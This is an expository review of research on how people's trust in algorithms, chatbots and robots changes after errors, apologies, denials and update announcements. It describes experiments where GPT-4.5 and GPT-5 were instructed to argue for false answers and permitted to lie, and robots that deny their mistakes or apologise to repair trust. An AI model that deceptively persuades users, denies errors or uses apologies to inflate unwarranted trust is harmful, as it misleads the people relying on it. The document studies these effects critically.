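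People's reliance on a model after it errs may depend less on its average error than on how obvious its mistakes are. Most Americans know that California has a great many airline passengers, so a model that ranked it 15th among the states would immediately lose credibility with them. If the model placed Nebraska equally far from its true rank, few would notice until they saw the answer. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman tested this distinction in four experiments in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*. Participants relied less on both a predictive model and a language model after mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognised than after equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. They also avoided another person after a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm. Part of what researchers have called algorithm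 aversion may therefore be a reaction to blatant mistakes, whether a person or an algorithm makes them.

Dietvorst has since proposed a different reason for betting on humans. In research with Soaham Bharti, which Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarises, he argues that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose one forecaster is always off by 5, while another is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. The second has the larger average error, 6. But if people's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, it averages 1.7 for the second and 2.2 for the first, so they will choose the second. People might then bet on a human for the chance of a very good forecast. The 2015 data fit this poorly, since participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to get a forecast exactly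 right. In Study 3b, even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63 percent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

If people avoid a model partly because they don't want to give up their own judgment, letting them keep some of it should make them more willing to use the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this with 288 people who predicted how 20 high-school students had scored on a mathematics test. Participants learned beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but they had not watched it make a particular error.

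When participants had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or use only their own, 32 percent chose the model. In a second group, choosing the model allowed participants to move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 percent chose it. In a third, it allowed them to overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, and 73 percent chose it. Participants who had the option of making changes also forecast more accurately and earned more. Those allowed to move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average, less than half the limit.

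A later study in the same paper found that the amount by which people could adjust the model's forecasts did not affect how many chose the model. In another study, participants received feedback and then decided whether to keep using the model. Those who could adjust its forecasts did not lose confidence in it after it erred, and were more willing to keep using it.

These results change how the original bet should be read. The people who rejected the fixed model had the same information about its errors as the people who accepted the adjustable one. Many of those who rejected it evidently still thought its forecasts were useful, but the all-or-nothing choice counted them as rejecting its advice entirely. The results don't show that adjustment cured their aversion, however, because choosing a model plus one's own corrections is different from choosing a model alone.

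### Deciding more than once

Someone who makes a single bet cannot change her mind after seeing the next forecast, but many real users of algorithms choose again every day. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin examined 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions by patients who could follow an algorithm's dose or set their own. Patients increased their use of the algorithm after their own mistakes by more than they reduced it after the algorithm's mistakes, the reverse of the asymmetry in the betting studies. A laboratory experiment then produced both patterns, with feedback shifting participants towards humans in one-off decisions and towards algorithms in repeated ones. The experiment is better evidence that repetition made the difference. The field data alone could not have shown this, because the patients had also chosen to use such a system and had their health at stake.

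When people make repeated decisions, the timing of an error also matters. In two experiments, *When Algorithms Err* (2023) compared the effect of a substantial error when people first used a predictive algorithm with the effect of one after long use. The early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while the late one had a smaller, temporary effect. The Bayesian model of the driver and her app predicts a similar pattern. Timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the predictions, which fits the results on adjustable forecasts.

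More recently, Han and Ko tested the effect of a single error in a three-round study of financial advice. In the second round, participants in some groups learned that the recommended fund had lost money. In an earlier experiment with no error, Han and Ko had given 189 South Korean adults who had invested in funds the same recommendation from either a human expert or an AI adviser. On seven-point scales, those advised by the AI reported more trust in their adviser than those advised by the human (4.79 against 4.44) and a stronger intention to rely on it (4.63 against 4.12), much as Logg and colleagues would have predicted.

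In the second study, the error lowered trust in the adviser by about 0.95 of a point relative to the group whose advice stayed accurate. The change in ratings over the three rounds did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers, so there was no sign that people judged the AI more harshly than the human.

Han and Ko also report that an explanation of the error, covering its cause and the system's limits, significantly improved the recovery of trust. The first and last ratings make this less convincing:

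| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The two groups that saw the error ended with almost the same level of trust. If the group that received the explanation gained more trust between the second and third rounds, it must have had less in the second. According to the paper, participants gave their second-round rating before the explanation, when both groups had seen the same thing. The larger recovery could therefore reflect a larger fall that had nothing to do with the explanation. Trust also rose by 0.28 points in the group that saw no error, more than in either of the others, which suggests that ratings would have drifted upwards over the three rounds even without an error.

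## Conversations with a language model that is repeatedly wrong

Unlike a statistical model that predicts a student's percentile, a chatbot can give reasons for its answers and respond to objections. This might help users notice a mistake, since false claims are harder to defend without contradiction, but a fluent argument might also talk them out of well-founded doubts. Jones and colleagues studied this in four experiments where people discussed several questions with the same advisor. In the harshest condition, the advisor argued for the wrong answer five times in a row.

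### Five conversations about trick questions

Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. For example, one question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). In a trial run with 90 students, average accuracy was 47 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

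Participants then discussed five of their questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered each question again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to persuade them of an assigned answer and permission to lie. It could refer to earlier conversations. Participants didn't know about these instructions, but they had read that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

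The first four conversations established the advisor's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The conversations covered questions that the participant had answered with especially high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. In every group the advisor agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. Participants who received outcome feedback also learned that two of their most confident answers were wrong, which gave them a reason to doubt themselves as well as the advisor.

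In the fifth conversation, the advisor always contradicted every participant's first answer. In three of the experiments, the advisor's final answer was right about half the time regardless of its earlier record, so people could not improve their results on average by following or resisting it. In the experiment with GPT-4.5 and feedback, participants' accuracy on the last question was 51 percent before the conversation and 47 percent after it.

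### How many people would switch by chance

To allow for people who would have changed their answer without any advice, Jones and colleagues compared the switch rate with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − *c*)/2

Here *c* is the person's confidence in the first answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Under the formula, the person knows the answer with probability *c* and repeats it. Otherwise they guess again and pick the other option half the time. The baseline switch rate is therefore 40 percent at a confidence of 20 percent, and 2.5 percent at a confidence of 95 percent. A switch rate of 30 percent would be unremarkable among people who had guessed but far above the baseline among people who had been nearly certain.

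The baseline assumes that people's stated confidence is accurate, but in these experiments 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The researchers also selected each person's most or least confident answers, and such extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. A group that answered the same questions twice without advice would have shown directly how often people switch answers by chance, but none of the experiments had one.

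When a question has only two options, an advisor known to be always wrong reveals the right answer by elimination. If the advisor says that the balloon moves backward, the listener can conclude that the balloon moves forward. In the last conversation, the advisor always contradicted the first answer, so everyone who had learned that it was always wrong should have kept that answer. Their switch rate should have been zero, which is below the baseline. People who switch at the baseline rate have learned to ignore the advisor, but they haven't learned to infer the right answer from its wrong ones.

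Whether four errors in a row justify that conclusion depends on what people believed beforehand. Under the Bayesian model of the driver and her app, a participant who has no idea of the answer should still follow the advisor if she firmly believed at the start that it was accurate, but should do the opposite of what it recommends if that belief was weak.

### With and without the right answer

The four experiments varied whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation, how sure they had been about the last question, and who or what advised them. The table gives the switch rates in the last conversation.

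| Last question | Advisor | Feedback | Right in all four | Right in two | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident answer | GPT-4.5 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Least confident answer | GPT-4.5 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident, correct answer | GPT-4.5 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident, correct answer | GPT-4.5 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| Confident, correct answer | Bare hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
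| Confident, correct answer | Bare hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| Confident answer, right or wrong | GPT-5 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Confident answer, right or wrong | Another participant | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The experiment in the first row had 123 participants, all of whom received feedback. The advisor's record mattered, although the only statistically significant difference in switch rates was between the always-right and always-wrong advisors. Among people with the always-wrong advisor, the share who switched to its answer when it contradicted them fell from 56 percent in the first conversation to 35 percent in the fourth. It then rose to 61 percent in the fifth, above the 40 percent baseline.

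The most likely reason for the rise is that people had been unsure about the last question but confident about the earlier ones. This resembles Lee and Moray's proposed rule that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The always-wrong advisor had lost much of its influence, but some people still preferred its answer to their own guess.

When the advisor had been right four times and then argued for a false answer, 96 percent of the 24 people who had started with the correct answer gave it up. They had little reason to doubt the advisor, since they had been unsure of their own answer and its record was perfect.

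The advisor's record made no difference in an otherwise identical experiment that gave its 128 participants no feedback. About nine in ten switched in every group. Because nobody revealed the right answers, many of the advisor's errors were not visible to participants, so this result does not show that people forgave the errors.

They did resist some of the mistakes. During the first four conversations, when the advisor contradicted an answer they felt confident about, 83 percent gave in to the always-right advisor and 53 percent to the always-wrong one. But those who had resisted false answers were no more cautious in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude from the disagreement that the advisor was unreliable. When people use chatbots at work, often nobody tells them the right answer in time to settle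 such a disagreement.

These two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in more than feedback. A third experiment, with 420 people in eight groups, assigned feedback at random. It also made the advisor's task harder. On the last question, the advisor now argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident in, at 95 percent on average. With feedback, 67 percent switched to the false answer if the advisor had always been right before, and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

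The 21 percent was not significantly above the baseline of about 3 percent either. But the group had only about 50 people, so this is weak evidence that the advisor had lost all its influence. Roughly one in five of them gave up an answer they had been almost certain of to follow an advisor they had seen fail four times out of four.

### Whether trust is lost or gained

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that experience can mainly reduce it. The experiments with unsure participants support this. Feedback lowered the switch rate for the always-wrong advisor from 89 percent without feedback to 61 percent. It raised the rate for the always-right advisor only from 90 to 95 percent, but that rate had almost no room to rise.

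The switch rate had more room to rise in the experiment with confident participants. Feedback raised it from 38 to 67 percent for the always-right advisor and lowered it from 48 to 21 percent for the always-wrong advisor. So a good record can increase an advisor's influence, at least when people have a firm opinion of their own. Part of the rise may have come from lost self-confidence, because feedback had also shown these participants that two of their own confident answers were wrong.

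### Bare hints

In half of the groups in the third experiment, participants saw a single message from "the LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation. The message named an answer as correct and gave no reasons. With feedback, 25 percent followed the last hint if the earlier hints had been right, and 6 percent did if the earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 19 and 16 percent.

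People therefore learned to discount a bad source even when it offered no argument and built no rapport. Psychologists call this learning a cue's validity, meaning how often the cue coincides with the right answer. Across all the groups, conversations changed 42 percent of final answers and hints changed 17 percent. Jones and colleagues interpret the results as two separate effects, with people learning the cue's validity and conversation adding persuasion.

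Support for the two-effects reading depends on how the record's effect is measured. A good record raised the share of people who switched by 46 percentage points in conversations and by 19 with hints, which looks as if conversation strengthened the record's effect. But the statistical test compares odds, the ratio of people who switch to people who don't. A good record multiplied these odds by about 7.6 in conversations (from 21/79 to 67/33) and by about 5.2 with hints (from 6/94 to 25/75), and the difference between the two effects was not significant. The record also had a larger effect on the change in people's confidence in conversations than with hints (37 points against 18), and this difference was barely significant. The two-effects reading is therefore plausible, but the experiment was too small to rule out that conversation also strengthens the record's effect.

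### When conversation exposes a mistake

The hints also help show when people can detect an error by themselves. In the groups without feedback, the chatbot won 81 percent of early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48 percent when it argued for a falsehood. With hints, people were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one, so something in the conversations must have helped people tell true answers from false ones.

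This advantage for the truth depended heavily on how confident people were. Jones and colleagues pooled the trials from all four experiments in which the advisor's record could not explain the result. Arguing for the truth raised the chatbot's success by about 17 percentage points among people who were 90 percent confident in their first answer, but by only about one point among those who were 50 percent confident. Conversation thus mainly protected people who already felt sure of the right answer, while people usually consult a chatbot about things they don't know. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that people moved less towards a language model's guess when it was wrong, but found no evidence that people who consulted the model became more accurate than the model alone.

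Occasionally the chatbot revealed its mistake by abandoning its position. One question was about when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that position in 54 percent of conversations. Across all questions, this happened in only 4 percent of conversations with a language model. When the model had contradicted the participant and then conceded, its success rate was 8 percent, compared with 71 percent when it maintained its position.

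GPT-5, the model in the last experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then removed the sourdough question and others that often led to concessions, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations where it argued for false answers to the remaining questions. A model that sticks to its position more consistently may therefore give users fewer clues that it is wrong.

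### Human advisors with the same record

The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paired some of them so that one advised the other. Like the model, the human advisors had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback. Their advisor had been right in either all four of the earlier conversations or two of them.

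Two errors in four conversations lowered the model's final switch rate from 90 to 55 percent, a drop of 35 points. Errors lowered the human advisors' rate by only 6 points, from 51 to 45 percent. Although errors reduced the model's rate more, the model still persuaded slightly more people after two errors than human advisors did after none, which is far from algorithm aversion in its usual sense.

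Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so the results don't show that people forgive other people more readily than chatbots. Of those who had talked to GPT-5, 94 percent correctly believed it was an AI, but 53 percent of those who had talked to a human also believed their advisor was an AI. The participants who mistook their human advisor for an AI switched about as often as those who believed their human advisor was human.

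What the advisors wrote probably mattered more. The typical message was 56 characters long from a human and 237 from the model. Human advisors also made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they defended the truth, compared with 5 percent for the model. One, for example, explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". When such an advisor turned out to be right, the listener had little reason to credit their knowledge. Participants thought that human advisors with a perfect record had rarely been wrong, and thought much the same of the model. But they rated their likelihood of following the advisor in a real situation at 4.3 out of 7 for the humans and 5.4 for the model. An experiment with knowledgeable human advisors could turn out differently.

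### Noticing unreliability without acting on it

At the end of each experiment, participants rated their advisor on several seven-point scales. Those who had received feedback about the always-wrong chatbot gave it 2.5 when asked how likely they would be to follow it in a real situation, yet 61 percent of them had just adopted its answer. Some of this gap arises because they gave the ratings after also learning the right answer to the last question. Someone with no idea of the answer may also follow an advisor that she wouldn't rely on for anything important.

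The ratings from the experiment with unsure participants and no feedback are harder to explain in this way. Asked how often the advisor had said something incorrect, people gave the always-right advisor 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, although they followed both equally often. They may have sensed that the always-wrong advisor was unreliable, but too vaguely to change their behaviour. Jones and colleagues also consider the reverse explanation, that people who had disagreed with the advisor more often later remembered it as wrong more often. The survey came only at the end, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

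Participants also rated how likely it was that the advisor had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. After four revealed errors, they rated honest error at 5.7 and instructed deception at 5.9, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for the always-right advisor. Participants hardly favoured one explanation over the other, although the model was following such instructions and could have answered the questions correctly.

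The distinction matters for what to do next. An advisor that doesn't know the answer is best ignored, while one that knows the answer and misleads on purpose is always wrong and so, on a question with two options, always informative. A run of errors can help to tell them apart. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the advisor is trying to mislead her, and that otherwise it is guessing. Four wrong answers in a row have a probability of 1/16 under guessing and 1 under deliberate deception, so her suspicion should rise to

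0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16) = 64 percent

On trick questions, however, an honest advisor may share the common misconceptions and do worse than guessing. If it is wrong 70 percent of the time, it has about a 24 percent chance of making four errors in a row, and her suspicion should rise only to about 32 percent. Participants' indecision was therefore defensible given what they had seen.

The survey questions may also have made people look more confused than they were. A participant who had correctly guessed that the chatbot was instructed to mislead could still agree that it "had incorrect information", since much of what it told her was incorrect. A forced choice between the two explanations would have better tested whether people can tell error from deception.

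### Would a reward make people more careful?

The participants had little reason to try hard because nobody paid them for correct answers. Three of the four experiments used psychology students at a single American university, who were about 21 on average. The experiment with older adults always included feedback, so it can't show whether they would also fail to learn without it.

Shaw and Nave (2026) added rewards in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, participants with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Consulting it also made people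 more confident, even when it had misled them.

In the third experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other half. Because the same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. They still accepted more than half of the faulty advice, perhaps because the chatbot was right on some puzzles and wrong on others, so the feedback gave them no simple rule to follow.

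Rewards may also affect how persuasion changes over time. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with an incentive to persuade them argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans for both right and wrong answers, but its advantage shrank over repeated interactions because it became less persuasive and they did not. Jones and colleagues found no comparable decline among unsure participants who received no feedback. The studies used different models, questions and incentives, so the reward is only one possible explanation for the difference.

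### From persuasion to ordinary use

The conversations were also brief, averaging 1.2 minutes in the experiment with feedback and unsure participants, and each participant had all five in one session. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen it succeed and fail on many kinds of question. Under the Bayesian model, such a user should react less to four new errors than a participant who first used the advisor ten minutes ago.

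Participants also had to answer without a search engine, so they could not look up the answer, which a doubtful user might do first. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which participants worked on three kinds of task with a chatbot and a search engine on the same screen. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in the chatbot's answers, measured how much of it ended up in the finished work, and logged what participants did along the way. This design can distinguish people who never doubted the chatbot from people who checked and were still misled.

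An assistant could still prompt people to think again without feedback on the correct answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a language model that changed its explanations according to how much the user trusted it. It gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low and an argument for the other answer when trust was high. With these explanations, overreliance among highly trusting users was 42 percent rather than 56, and underreliance among distrustful users was 44 percent rather than 65. The method requires an assistant that will argue against its own recommendations, which the advisors in the persuasion experiments were instructed not to do.

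The largest difference from everyday use is that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded by newer models, were ordered to defend an assigned answer. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer without being told to may back down as soon as its user objects. The switch rates therefore apply best where a model is set up to hold its position, such as a shopping assistant that steers customers towards a particular product.

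## A warehouse robot that apologises: experiments on trust repair

People in the chatbot experiments judged their advisor by whether its answers turned out to be right. An advisor can also comment on its own mistakes, and a company that wants people to keep using its machines has a reason to make the machines apologise. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tested whether apologies work, but mostly by asking people to rate their trust, so the results are weaker evidence about reliance.

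### Ten boxes and three errors

In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 400 people in the United States work in a virtual warehouse. A robot picked a box from a stack and presented it to the participant, who compared its serial number with the number on a monitor and then approved or rejected the box. Participants earned a point for every right decision, including rejecting a wrong box, and lost a point for every wrong decision. The highest scorers received a $5 bonus.

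The robot handled ten boxes and picked the wrong one at boxes 3, 6 and 9. In one group it apologised each time ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"). In another it denied the error ("I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong"), and in a third it made a promise ("I'll do better next time and get the right box"). A fourth group heard nothing after the errors, and a fifth worked with a robot that made none. Each group had 80 people.

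Participants answered three questions about their trust before each error, and again after the error and any message. The outcome was the difference between the two ratings. Nobody rated the robot between the error and the message, so any estimate of how far trust would have fallen without a message has to come from the silent group. After each of the three errors, the change in trust was significantly worse in that group than in the group with the faultless robot.

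Relying on the robot could make little difference in this game, because participants had to approve or reject every box themselves, and those who checked carefully lost nothing when the robot made mistakes. Someone who trusted the robot completely could have approved boxes without reading the numbers, but the analysis covers only the ratings. The researchers also excluded and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, which is a sensible precaution online but may have removed the people most likely to approve a wrong box.

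Participants could also check the robot's messages against what they saw. The denial contradicted the two numbers in front of them, and the robot kept its promise for two boxes before breaking it.

### Seeing a mind in the robot

Esterwood and Robert suspected that an apology works only on people who think the robot can be sorry. So after a training round, they asked participants to rate the robot's capacity for feelings such as fear or joy, which the researchers call conscious experience. Participants also rated its intentional agency, meaning its capacity to plan, learn and control itself.

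Perceived agency made no detectable difference to the effect of any message, including the promise, but perceived experience did. Each extra point on the experience scale went with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology, 0.32 after a denial and 0.15 after silence, and 0.01 points less favourable after a promise.

Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and denials both work better on people who see more feeling in the robot, but the evidence is weaker for denials. Someone who credits a robot with feelings may be kinder to it whatever it says, so both groups need to be compared with the silent group. The apology group's slope was 0.29 points steeper than the silent group's, a statistically significant difference, while the denial group's was 0.17 points steeper, which was not significant.

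Participants also brought their own perceptions of the robot's experience to the study, so another trait may explain the result. Making a robot seem more sensitive would not necessarily make its apologies work better. Other research also suggests that trust repair depends on the listener. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a 2025 study of human-robot collaboration, found that people with a strong general tendency to trust were more receptive to apologies. It also found that denials caused more discomfort than apologies or offers of compensation.

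### How much the messages help

Esterwood and Robert also ran a study that included explanations, *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), which had 240 participants, according to Innovation Toronto. They found that none of the four strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three errors, and that denials did worst. The World Economic Forum (2023) quotes Robert as saying that the results support the adage in the paper's title.

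Full recovery may be the wrong standard, though. The robot in the 400-person study was right about seven boxes in ten. A participant might have started out expecting 90 percent accuracy and given that belief as much weight as ten observed boxes. Under the Bayesian model of the driver and her app, seven correct answers and three errors should then lower the participant's estimate to 16/20, or 80 percent. If the robot in the 240-person study was similarly unreliable, a message that fully restored trust would have misled people about its reliability.

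In the 400-person study, letting each message's effect vary from one error to the next did not significantly improve the statistical model, so the adage does not mean that messages stop working after the third error. Apologies and denials seemed to remain effective throughout among people who saw a lot of feeling in the robot.

A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared repair strategies with no repair. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations did best but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood called the effect too small to be practically meaningful.

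Psychologists conventionally call a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations small. If the effect were that size, a random participant who heard a repair message would report more trust than a random participant who heard none about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The effect could still be larger than average in some groups, such as people who believe a robot can be sorry. The average also combines different kinds of violation, and the effect depends on the kind.

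### A weak sensor or a risky decision

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) varied the reason for the same trust violation, whereas the warehouse experiment kept the error the same and varied the messages. The 44 participants, all students, carried out two simulated military missions on a computer. A partner that could detect explosives walked ahead and told them which way to go. The partner was a four-legged robot for half of the participants and a human soldier for the rest. In both cases, an experimenter in the next room controlled the partner.

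The partner's first instruction led the participant safely past an explosive. After the second, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, which startled the participant but did no harm. The partner then gave one of two explanations. In one mission it admitted that it had failed to advise correctly, adding, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger because they were losing time. Every participant heard both explanations, in varying order.

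Participants rated their partner's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether the partner acted in their interest) and integrity. Ratings of the human and robot partners did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Explanation | Aspect | After the safe route | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
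| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Risky choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Risky choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Risky choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner blamed its sensor, all three ratings rose significantly. Benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely, but ability regained only 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost. After the partner admitted to a deliberate risk, ability rose by a similar amount, integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further.

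Every mission in the experiment included an explanation, so the results can't show how much trust would have recovered without one. Ability ratings rose by about half a point whichever explanation people heard, and some of that rise may reflect the time that had passed since the explosion. Time is much less likely to explain the difference in benevolence ratings, which were almost the same after both explosions but ended more than a point apart.

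Trust can recover even when a robot admits that it made a choice. The robot in Webb and colleagues' firefighting game also put something else ahead of the player, and trust recovered almost completely when the robot explained that it had been evacuating someone. People may find it easier to accept being put second to a person in danger than to a timetable. But the studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. For example, the firefighting robot came back and worked normally, which may have helped restore trust.

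After a moral violation, making up for the damage may repair trust better than words. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly broke participants' trust during an online task and followed each violation with a repair message. Moral violations did more harm to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Offers of compensation were the most effective repair.

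For ordinary errors, the weak-sensor explanation is odd because participants rated the partner's ability higher just after learning that its equipment could miss explosives. Kox and colleagues had expected this admission to limit the recovery in ability ratings. They suggest that accepting responsibility worked as an apology, or that participants blamed the sensor rather than the partner. Some participants made that distinction in their written answers, even about the robot. But the distinction doesn't make the robot safer to follow, because a weak sensor can miss explosives even if the algorithm is competent.

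The rise could be reasonable if people had feared something worse, such as a partner that wasn't looking for explosives at all. Participants had instructions to stay close to the partner throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed it by choice. Their answers about whether they would take the partner on another mission did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

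### Announcing a new model

An advisor can also regain trust by performing better. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) combined better performance with different messages. Half of the 300 participants judged an AI's identification of shapes, and the other half judged its identification of animals. The AI was in fact a script that was right in 80 percent of the first ten trials, 20 percent of the next ten and 80 percent of the last ten.

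Nobody told the participants which answers were right. They could recognise errors on familiar items, such as a rectangle that the AI called a circle, but not on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had invented some of the shapes, including the "Scleratice", so nobody could know them. Participants used the AI's answers on familiar items to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones. The odds that they agreed with the AI about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just got a familiar one right.

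Before the last ten trials, four of the five groups saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to improve or announced that its underlying model had been updated. The fifth group saw no message. All groups then got equally accurate advice and afterwards rated their trust on a seven-point scale. The table shows how each message changed the final rating compared with no message, after adjusting for earlier trust. Some figures come from subtracting the differences the paper reports between pairs of messages.

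| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Trust had fallen by 0.74 points with shapes and 0.70 with animals when the AI got worse. Announcing an update therefore raised trust by about as much as the errors had lowered it, on top of the partial recovery from better performance alone. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but its advantage over silence was less than two standard errors in both tasks, so the study is only weak evidence that apologising works better than saying nothing.

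Participants' comments suggest why a promise had so little effect. One assumed the AI was already doing its best, and another thought a machine's promise couldn't be authentic. An update gives people a reason to expect better answers, even from a machine without intentions. It may also have made them less likely to suspect the AI of misleading them on purpose.

If a new model really has replaced the old one, the old model's errors and successes are both weaker evidence about the next answer. A user should therefore move back towards what she believed before she saw any answers. In this experiment, trust after the update message ended higher than in the first phase, although the AI was only as accurate as it had been then.

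Pareek and colleagues compared good performance plus a message with good performance alone. They had no group in which the AI announced an update but stayed at 20 percent. Such a group would have shown how quickly people notice that an announced improvement hasn't happened. They analysed the messages' effect only on trust ratings. Participants' agreement with the AI on unfamiliar items could have shown whether the update message changed what they did.

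In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apologetic expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly repaired their belief in its reliability. Optimistic participants tended to accept a single error as normal and didn't much care about the apology, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct its mistake.

### When a successful apology does harm

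Most of these studies treat a larger recovery of trust as a better result, but an apology doesn't make a machine more accurate. If people were right to trust it less after the error, an apology that restores their trust makes that trust less warranted than if the machine hadn't apologised. Esterwood and Robert raise this problem themselves and warn that it could lead to physical harm as well as misplaced trust.

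The cost is easy to see if the checker in the warehouse can choose whether to read the serial number. Suppose that reading it takes time worth 0.4 points. Approving a wrong box costs 2 points compared with catching it, since the checker loses a point instead of earning one. If the robot is right with probability *p*, checking is worthwhile as long as

2 × (1 − *p*) > 0.4

which means as long as *p* is below 80 percent. A checker who correctly thinks that the robot is right 70 percent of the time will read every number. If an apology raises her estimate to 85 percent, she will stop. She then saves 0.4 points per box but loses an average of 0.6 to errors she would have caught.

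The same apology can also help. Suppose the robot is right 90 percent of the time, but after one bad error she estimates 75 percent. She now spends 0.4 points checking each box to avoid an average loss of 0.2. If the apology raises her estimate to 85 percent, she stops checking and gains 0.2 points per box. So whether trust repair is desirable depends on how reliable the robot is and how far trust has fallen below that reliability. Researchers can't learn either from a rating on a seven-point scale, because the rating has no fixed relation to a percentage of correct boxes.

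This matters most for machines that improve, because people may give up on a robot that has since learned from its mistakes. Esterwood considers this a real loss. According to the World Economic Forum, he advises making sure a robot has mastered a task before it tries to repair trust. That would remove much of the problem, but only if the machine or its maker can detect whether the fault is gone.

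The repair strategies also differ in how they are supposed to work. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), denials work by misinforming people, promises by encouraging them to forget, and explanations by informing them. If that is right, a successful denial or promise would leave the user with worse evidence about the robot than she had before. Apologies raise a different worry, because designers could make them more persuasive by giving the robot a friendly manner that encourages people to believe it has feelings. Esterwood and Robert acknowledge that critics consider this deceptive.

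### Explanations that show when to rely

The best reply to the objection is that some messages give users information they can act on. From a true explanation, people can learn which of the machine's future answers to doubt. It may lower their trust in some situations and raise it in others, and both changes can improve calibration.

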